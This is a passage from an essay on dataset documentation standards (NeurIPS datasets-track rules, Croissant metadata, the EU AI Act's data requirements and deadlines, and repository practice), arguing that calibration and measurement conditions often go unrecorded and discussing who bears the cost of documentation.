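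The 2026 NeurIPS rules come closer to covering measurement conditions than the Croissant vocabulary does. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS asks for the collection period, the geographic scope, "any instruments or protocols used", and the cleaning and filtering steps. For labels, it asks for the instructions to annotators, quality checks and agreement scores where available. Omitting required information may be grounds for rejection. In its online form for these entries, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, NeurIPS also asks authors to consider the conditions of data collection and to state who or what carried out each step.

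Neither the guidelines nor the form mentions calibration, reference measurements or the order of recording. As with the datasheet template, the laboratory that measured gas A in January and gas B in June could probably satisfy the rule without revealing that gas and month were confounded.

Journals differ in the documentation they ask for. Dataset descriptions in *Scientific Data* have a technical validation section, where calibration results fit naturally. Medical journals may ask for a checklist such as TRIPOD+AI, which covers the source and dates of the data.

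Repositories mostly ask for less documentation. Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse create the basic Croissant entries automatically, but authors who submit to NeurIPS have to add the responsible-AI entries themselves. According to Longjohn and colleagues, several popular repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as providing infrastructure and do not review the data.

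Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. It requires suitable practices for matters including the data's origin and collection, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Annex IV, which lists the contents of a system's technical documentation, explicitly mentions datasheets. These should cover the provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data where relevant.

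Neither text mentions calibration or instrument settings. A regulator could still argue that a company that relies on sensor data but never checks its sensors lacks suitable practices. The Act places the duty on the provider of the AI system, so a university that only publishes a dataset does not have to write a datasheet under Article 10. A company that wants to use the dataset may ask the university for one. The company must keep its technical documentation available for the authorities but need not publish it, which limits its value to other users of the data.

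These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight categories of high-risk use in Annex III, and left the data governance requirements unchanged. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also has the Act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and thinks the amendments mainly provided more time.

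| Rule | Applies | What it covers | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS datasets track, first version | From 2021 | Documentation in any suitable form | Not mentioned |
| NeurIPS datasets track, current version | 2026 submissions | Dates, place, instruments, processing, labelling | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 | Origin, collection, labelling, cleaning | Not mentioned |
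| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2028 | The same | Not mentioned |

Companies should start keeping records before the deadlines. A system that reaches the market in 2028 may well depend on measurements from 2026, and if a reference measurement from that year is missing, nobody will be able to go back and make it.

### Who bears the cost

The main objection to documentation is that makers do the work while other people benefit. Filling in a basic Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset, according to a figure cited in *Croissant Baker*, and a full datasheet for an instrument takes much longer. Arda and colleagues note that in a survey after NeurIPS 2025, 16% of respondents from the datasets track reported difficulties with their submission, mainly because of hosting and Croissant metadata. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and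 Models* (2021) warns that documentation standards may make it harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers to publish.

The time spent writing a datasheet is easy to justify for a popular dataset. If the datasheet takes eight hours to write and saves each of 100 users five minutes, it saves more time than it took. But most datasets never have that many users. Yang and colleagues found that 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads on Hugging Face. Writing a thorough datasheet for every upload would waste a lot of work, but makers cannot know in advance which datasets will become popular, and they can record measurement conditions only at the time of measurement. It makes sense to log dates, serial numbers and calibrations for every dataset and to postpone longer descriptions until people start to use it.

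Longjohn and colleagues suggest giving dataset makers more credit. Repositories can assign each dataset a permanent identifier, provide a standard citation and count how often people use the data. This would give makers more reason to publish good datasets. It would do less to encourage documentation, since a maker receives the same citation whether or not the dataset includes a detailed calibration record.

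### Routine answers

Some evidence favours required fields. Rondina and colleagues found licence information for all 25 datasets from OpenML and all 25 from UCI, but for only 68% of those on Kaggle and 48% on Hugging Face. They found information about missing values for every OpenML dataset and for none on Hugging Face. Differences this large suggest that a repository's form strongly influences what its users learn. NeurIPS could probably get many more calibration dates just by adding a field for them.

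A licence is easy to enter, though, because a maker only has to choose one from a list. Makers might fill in a compulsory calibration field with answers such as "calibrated as usual". The form could discourage such answers by asking for a date, a reference value and a reading, and by accepting "not calibrated" and "unknown" as valid answers.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that conference checklists and datasheets lack standard, measurable criteria for data quality. It proposes a rubric with ten aspects, including annotation methods, quality checks and reproducibility. The team applied the rubric by hand to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track, and used language models to rate papers from other conferences. Unlike a count of completed fields, such a rubric can distinguish vague answers from specific ones. The score still depends on what the dataset's creators report,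 so a detailed but invented calibration record could score well.

Good documentation can also be too general. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a collection that covers four countries and four languages and has an exemplary data statement. For the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators had a kappa of only 0.13. With two equally common labels, that would mean they agreed on 56.5% of items, compared with 50% by chance. A user who relied on the statement for the whole collection would not have known that the Kenyan labels were so unreliable. Similarly, an average error for 20 sensors can conceal one that failed. Makers should therefore report quality separately for each language, site or sensor.

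### False and outdated statements

Nobody has to check a datasheet before its maker publishes it, so errors can last for years. The German credit dataset in the UCI repository, which dates from 1994, contains a bank's customer records, each labelled as a good or bad credit risk. Longjohn and colleagues report that its documentation mixes up or wrongly describes the categories of eight variables, including the type of housing. Ulrike Grömping traced papers about the origin of the data, worked out the correct meanings and donated a corrected version in 2019. Many researchers have used the original anyway.

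File-validation software would not have found this error, because every code in the table was permitted. Someone had to read the old papers to find it. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to review datasets before release and collect reports from users afterwards. They acknowledge that this is difficult for a repository that hosts data from every field, and suggest it could draw on a network of outside experts or require a peer-reviewed paper about the dataset.

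Some statements about measurement are easier to check than the meaning of a housing code. A program could compare the stated collection period with the timestamps in the file, count the serial numbers, or recalculate concentrations from the stored voltages and the calibration equation. If the results disagree with the datasheet, the repository could ask the maker to explain before publication. These checks work only if the maker has provided these data.

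Documentation can also become inaccurate over time. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* warns that people may make harmful decisions based on outdated documentation. If a datasheet names a sensor that technicians have since replaced, a user may rule out a sensor change as the cause of a shift. A date on every entry would at least show the user how old the information is.
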